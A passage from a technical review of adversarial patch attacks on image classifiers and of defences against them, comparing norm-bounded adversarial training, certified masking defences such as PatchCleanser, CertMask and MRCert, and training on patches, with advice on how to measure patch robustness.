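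Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why adversarial training might have this effect. In a linear model with weights θ, the worst attack within a cap ε turns the squared error into

(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

For an L2 cap, ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for an L∞ cap it is the sum of their absolute values. Suppose an object clue and a background clue both equal 1, and the model has to output 1. A weight of 1 on the object alone has length 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each clue has length 0.71, so training with an L2 cap favours using the background as well. The weights sum to 1 in both cases, so training with an L∞ cap favours neither option. If the background clue were twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on it alone would be enough, and training with an L∞ cap would also favour using the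 background.

They tested this on 20 robust ResNets from Salman and colleagues, half trained with L2 caps and half with L∞ caps. One test pastes objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one, and measures how much accuracy falls with the random background. Nine of the ten L2 networks showed a larger fall than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten L∞ networks did. For the ResNet-50 with an L2 cap of 5, the relative fall in accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. In a second test, with land and water birds on matching or swapped backgrounds, all ten L2 networks and six L∞ networks showed a larger fall than their ordinary counterparts.

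This reliance lowers accuracy when familiar backgrounds change. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in people's homes, often in unusual places and from unusual angles. Robust networks lose a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary networks do. Both lose about the same share on pictures with noise or blur, which keep the object in its original background. The unusual angles may account for part of the ObjectNet loss, so the tests with swapped backgrounds are better evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

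### Newer architectures

The evidence on backgrounds comes almost entirely from convolutional networks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi got similar results with six more convolutional designs, though some wide ResNets trained with L∞ caps seemed to rely less on backgrounds than the ordinary version. Transformers may differ. When Moayeri, Pope and colleagues greyed out the backgrounds and retrained only the final layer, ordinary transformers were the only networks that kept their accuracy. Neither study tested a robust transformer.

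The XCiT results suggest that the cue-conflict effect for shape extends to transformers. But the twelve robust networks in the newer test by Kim and colleagues were all ResNet-50s, so the main objection to that effect remains untested on transformers.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 more recent models on visible changes, including coloured geometric masks. Larger models made fewer errors on average. The paper uses "adversarial fine-tuning" to mean training on these masks, so its fine-tuning results are not evidence about norm-bounded training. ResNet-50s trained this way handled new mask layouts but not new colours, which suggests that even training on visible changes may protect only against changes that look much like those used in training.

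### A patch placed away from the object

If a network relies on the background, a patch can do harm without touching the object, either by covering useful scenery or by adding scenery that suggests another class. This effect is probably small for the robust networks in ImageNet-Patch, because they were trained with L∞ caps, and the evidence that such training increases background reliance is mixed. A patch also changes much less of the background than a background swap does. If the object fills a third of the picture, a 50×50 patch covers only about 7.5% of the background. In Croce and Hein's position maps, the patch does the most damage over the object, which is consistent with a small background effect.

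The target class probably matters too. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that networks use water to classify ships and twigs to classify birds. A patch with a water texture might therefore raise the ship score more easily than any background texture could raise the sock score. Most of the ten ImageNet-Patch targets are household objects without such distinctive surroundings. Patches for targets that do have them could succeed more often against robust networks, especially those trained with L2 caps.

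## How patch robustness is measured, and how defences built for patches compare

Robust accuracy under patch attack depends on the attack as well as the model. A stronger attack might succeed on pictures where a weaker one fails, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Most of the choices in a patch test can weaken the attack.

### Loss, steps and restarts

An ordinary DeiT-B seemed to keep 13.1% accuracy against a patch in a fixed position, but Croce and Hein reduced that to 0% with a better-optimised attack. The 13.1% therefore reflected the weakness of the first attack, not robustness in the network. Croce and Hein used a loss based on scores, which Carlini and Wagner had found more reliable than one based on probabilities, and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size during the attack. They didn't test the loss and the optimiser separately, so it isn't clear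 which mattered more.

The number of attack steps can matter just as much. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained a small CIFAR-10 network on patches in random places and then attacked it. Its error rate rose from 16.4% with 10 steps per patch to 37.9% with 500 and 57.2% with 1,000. At 100 steps, increasing the number of random starting points from 3 to 30 also raised the error rate, from 18.1% to 33.0%.

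An ordinary network had an error rate of 96.9% after only 10 steps and 100% after 1,000. The 10-step attack therefore overstates the robustness of the defended network far more than that of the ordinary one. At 10 steps the defence seems to prevent errors on 80% of the pictures, but at 1,000 steps on only 43%. The defended network's error rate was still climbing steeply at 1,000 steps, so even the 1,000-step attack probably understates it. A tester can check whether an attack is too weak by adding steps until the error rate stops changing.

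### Position and size

Testing with the patch in a fixed position usually makes a model look more robust than it is. Rao and colleagues also attacked an ordinary network trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Its error rate was 12.5% with the patch near the top left corner, 95.4% with the patch in random positions and 98.8% when the attack could move the patch to raise the loss. A fixed-position test is even more misleading when the network was trained on patches in the same position. A network trained on patches in that corner had an error rate of 3.0% when the test patch was there too, and 93.9% when the attack chose the position.

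If an attack can choose where to place the patch, it may cover the object. Rao and colleagues avoid this by keeping patches out of the central 10×10 pixels of each 32×32 image. This makes errors better evidence of the effect of the patch's content, but it also rules out positions where a patch might do the most damage. A control patch of random pixels, like the one Pintor and colleagues used, separates the effect of the content from the effect of covering the object without restricting the attacker.

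Small patches also make a model look more robust, and testing at only one size can rank models wrongly. In the face-recognition tests by Wu and colleagues, small patches harmed most norm-trained networks more than the ordinary one, while larger patches harmed them less. Testing at several sizes would reveal such a reversal. The patch's share of the picture is also an imperfect measure of how much of the object it hides, because a patch covering 5% of a photograph can hide all of a small object or hardly any of a large one.

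### The attacker's access and goal

Testing a model with patches made on other models understates what an attacker with access to the tested model could do. Tests of defences that add extra processing around a classifier can have the same problem. If the tester optimises the patch on the classifier alone and then turns the defence on, the test is a kind of transfer attack, and an attacker who knows about the defence might do better.

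An untargeted attack suits a test of robust accuracy because it can succeed through whichever error is easiest to cause. A targeted patch must cause one particular error, which is harder, so robust accuracy measured with one tends to be too high. But results from an untargeted attack, such as Croce and Hein's, show almost nothing about how easily a patch can force a chosen class.

The targeted success rate is equally incomplete without robust accuracy, because a low rate can have different causes. A classifier that labelled every picture "golden retriever" would never output "banana", but it would be useless. The rate can also be low because the patch hardly affects the model, as with the ordinary transformers that Kumar and Agarwal tested.

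### Digital and printed patches

Digital tests can make a model look less robust than it would be in use, because the attacker controls every pixel of the patch exactly. A printed sticker loses some colours and looks different as the light and camera angle change. Tests with printed patches include these effects, but they usually use too few photographs to measure attack success rates precisely.

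*REAP*, by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, offers a compromise between digital and physical tests for object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a scene. The benchmark contains 14,651 road signs in street photographs, with a transformation for each sign that fits a digital patch to its angle and lighting. Existing attacks failed on most of the images. Success on simpler synthetic images correlated poorly with success on REAP, and lighting and patch position made the most difference. Detectors trained on patches stopped almost all the attacks, with a small loss of accuracy on unpatched images. Classifiers may behave differently, but these results are a reason not to treat digital success rates as predictions for real stickers.

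### A minimal test of resistance to targeting

The claim that robust models resist targeting needs a test in which the attacker has full access and the same attack demonstrably works on ordinary models. At a minimum, a tester should do the following:

1. Choose robust models of several designs and, for each, an ordinary network of the same design.
2. Pick target classes at random before seeing any results, and use test pictures that show none of them.
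3. For each model and target, optimise a universal 50×50 patch with that model's own gradients, using a loss based on scores and several random starts. Add steps until the success rate stops rising.
4. Paste the patches at random positions into pictures not used to make them, and repeat with larger patches.
5. Run the same pictures without a patch, with a patch of random pixels and with a small photograph of the target.
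6. Run a separate untargeted attack, and report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and targeted success rate for every model.

If the attack also fails on ordinary networks, a low success rate on the robust ones isn't evidence that they resist patches. Testing unpatched images shows how often a model outputs the target class anyway. A patch of random pixels shows how much covering part of the object hurts classification, and a photograph of the target shows whether an optimised patch works better than a plain image.

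The test also needs many pictures. If none of 1,000 independent pictures produces the target, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, the rate measured for two of the robust models on ImageNet-Patch. The claim would hold up if targeted success on robust models stayed close to the unpatched rate at patch sizes where the same procedure regularly succeeds on ordinary models. If success rose with patch size, the useful result would be the size at which targeting starts to work.

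### Two rounds of masking

Some defences avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that no patch up to a certain size can change the output for a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the defence classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower limit on accuracy against the strongest possible patch of that size, whereas testing with a particular attack gives only an upper limit.

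*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes the best-known method, which works with any classifier and covers parts of the picture with blank squares called masks. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and lays out the masks so that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 32×32 patch, about 2% of a 224×224 picture, the standard grid has 6×6 masks of 64×64 pixels each, and neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart. Along one axis, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the second covers 33 to 96, so a patch starting at pixel 32 fits inside the first mask and one starting at pixel 33 fits inside the second.

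Suppose a photograph of a golden retriever has a banana patch on it. In the first round, the defence makes 36 copies, each with a different mask, and classifies them all. If the predictions all agree, as they usually do on a clean picture, the defence outputs that class and stops. Here, the classifier labels 34 copies "banana". It labels the copy whose mask hides the whole patch "golden retriever", and a copy whose mask hides part of the patch "tennis ball".

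In the second round, the defence checks each minority prediction by keeping its mask in place and adding every mask in turn. The mask that led to "golden retriever" already hides the patch, so the classifier predicts "golden retriever" for all 36 new copies, and the defence outputs that class. The mask that led to "tennis ball" leaves some of the patch visible. When a second mask hides the rest, the prediction changes to "golden retriever", so the defence discards "tennis ball". If no minority prediction passes this check, the defence outputs the majority class.

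To certify a clean test picture, the defender classifies it under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself, and the classifier must be right on all of them. Once a mask covers the patch, the patched picture is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so the classifier is right on that too. The first-round predictions can't all agree on a wrong class, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct class. A wrong minority prediction can't pass the second round, because one of the added masks hides the patch and again gives the correct class. The defence can't fall back on a wrong majority either, because the correct class would then be in the minority and would pass the second round.

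### PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet

With a vision transformer (ViT) as the classifier, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier certified defence reached 26.0%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 66.4% for a 1% patch, 59.0% for 3%, 46.1% for 8% and 20.5% for 25%. An unrotated patch of the size used in ImageNet-Patch covers 5%, so certified accuracy against it should be between 46% and 59%.

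With a ResNet instead of the transformer, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image is 53.0%. Croce and Hein's attack reduced adversarially trained networks to between 14.5% and 21.9% accuracy with a patch a quarter of that area. The studies used different networks and test images, but the comparison is safer than usual because PatchCleanser's figure is a lower limit on accuracy under attack and the others are upper limits. An ordinary network with a defence designed for patches therefore withstands them much better than a network trained on norm-bounded perturbations.

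A certificate also rules out a successful targeted attack on that picture. But a certified accuracy of 62.1% only guarantees that targeted attacks succeed on at most 37.9% of pictures, which is far too loose to test whether the true rate is below 1%.

The guarantee covers only the patches the defender planned for. When Xiang and colleagues extended the masks to cover rectangles of any shape with up to 1% of the pixels, certified accuracy on 500 images fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. It was 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. The masks also don't protect against small changes spread over the whole image, because no mask can remove them.

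### Recent work on certification

PatchCleanser can certify a picture only if the classifier recognises it with large parts hidden. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that classifiers with ordinary training almost never meet this condition on traffic signs. PatchCleanser certified 1.7% of GTSRB pictures for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit pictures for the small network.

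Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on pictures with pairs of PatchCleanser's masks applied, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The guarantee still holds because its proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained. The defended ResNet-50 was 85.7% accurate under an actual attack, but that figure is less reliable because the attack targeted the network without its defence.

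*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the second round of masking. It arranges its masks so that exactly six of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, CertMask outputs that class. Otherwise, it outputs the majority class. The paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13.4 percentage points more than PatchCleanser with the same type of classifier.

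The theorems in *CertMask* prove that the masks cover every position often enough, but not that this vote withstands every patch. Suppose the six masks that hide a banana patch, and a seventh that hides most of it, all give "golden retriever". If all the other masks give "banana", no class appears exactly six times, and the output is "banana". The 75.5% is therefore not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The saving in computation is also doubtful. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, their settings for a 2% patch need about 1,200 masks, more than the 666 combinations in PatchCleanser's certification.

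Another limitation is that, in actual use, nobody knows whether a picture already contains a patch. PatchCleanser's test can be adapted to work without the correct label by checking whether the prediction stays the same under every pair of masks. But if a patch has changed the prediction on a picture that PatchCleanser would otherwise certify, the mask that hides the patch restores the original prediction, so the picture fails the test.

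*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks. When an image seems to be patched, MRCert looks for one mask after which adding any three more leaves the prediction unchanged. If it finds one, it certifies that prediction. In a test with 500 ImageNet images, it returned the correct class with a certificate for 35.1% of the patched images that the undefended classifier got wrong when patches were 16×16, and 24.8% when they were 32×32. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none at either patch size.

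The stronger certificate is harder to obtain. For 32×32 patches, MRCert certifies 39.5% of clean ImageNet images and PatchCURE 53.4%, with almost the same clean accuracy (81.3% and 81.4%). Zhou and colleagues also assume that the input image contains at most one patch of the size the defence was designed for.

Other methods guarantee only that they will detect a patch that changes the prediction, so an attacker can still force the system to raise an alert instead of giving an answer. Xiang and colleagues ran one such method, Minority Reports, with PatchCleanser's masks and certified detection for up to 74.3% of ImageNet pictures, but at a clean accuracy of about 84%, its certified rate was about 60%, similar to PatchCleanser's. HiCert, a newer detection method from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), also involves a trade-off between the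 share of certified pictures and false alerts.

### Training on patches

A developer can also adapt adversarial training to patches. Rao and colleagues filled half of each training batch with clean pictures and half with patched ones. Each patch was 8×8 pixels, or 6.25% of the picture, and the attack optimised it for that picture alone. After each change to the patch's pixels, the attack moved the patch by two pixels and kept the new position if the loss rose.

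The table shows error rates on unmodified pictures and under the strongest attack, which also searched for the best position.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, no patch | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, no patch | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random pixels | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Optimised, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
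| Optimised, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Optimised, position search | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training with the position search cuts the error rate from 100% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.8% to 10.6% on GTSRB, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training with random pixels helps little on CIFAR-10, so the network has to train on optimised patches, not just pictures with missing parts.

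The position search may not be worth the extra computation it takes at every step, though. Rao and colleagues also compared training methods given equal computation. On CIFAR-10, random positions with more optimisation steps gave an error rate of 35.7% against the strongest attack, better than any result in the table. On GTSRB, a version of the search that takes less computation still beat random positions, by 10.4% to 20.0%.

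Training on patches also helped against a universal patch for one CIFAR-10 target class, although the networks had been trained only on untargeted patches fitted to single pictures. With the universal patch, the ordinary network misclassified 74.8% of the pictures. The network trained with the position search misclassified 9.1%, which is close to its error rate without a patch, so it can have misclassified at most 9.1% of the pictures as the target class. This is a white-box result and doesn't show what norm-based training would achieve.

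These figures can't be ranked against ImageNet results. The networks choose among 10 or 43 classes instead of 1,000, and the pictures are only 32×32 pixels. The patches cover a share of the picture about twelve times as large as Croce and Hein's, but can't touch the centre. Rao and colleagues also measured errors under particular attacks, so a stronger attack might cause more, whereas PatchCleanser's certified accuracy holds against every attack the certificate covers.

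Even results on the same dataset can be hard to compare. Rao and colleagues' attack reduced an ordinary GTSRB network's accuracy to 1.2%. Saxena and colleagues' attack, which used a patch covering 2.4% of the picture and 100 optimisation steps at one random position, left another such network about 76% accurate. The networks and test pictures also differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the attacks, so these figures are not good evidence that one network is far more robust than the other.

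### What the defences cost

Norm-based training substantially lowers clean accuracy on average. On ImageNet, Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points, with individual models ranging from 20.5 points below an ordinary network of the same design to 0.4 points above it. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% clean accuracy, 13.1 points below the best ordinary classifier. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, models trained with a cap of 8/255 lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

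PatchCleanser lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, from 84.8% to 83.9% with the transformer and from 82.3% to 81.6% with the ResNet, but it needs extra computation for every picture it classifies. The transformer version took 672 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. A norm-trained network needs only one pass per picture after training, and it resists small changes to the whole picture, which PatchCleanser doesn't address. For a developer worried only about patches, though, norm-based training lowers accuracy more and protects less.

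No current leaderboard appears to rank robust models by their resistance to patches. Bunzel's 2026 survey covers four RobustBench tracks, two for CIFAR-10 and one each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and all four use norm-bounded attacks. ImageNet-Patch allows a quick comparison, but only with fixed patches made on ordinary networks. Kimhi and colleagues' larger dataset records the effect of patches at 12,544 positions per image, but it has results for all these positions only for an ordinary ResNet-50.
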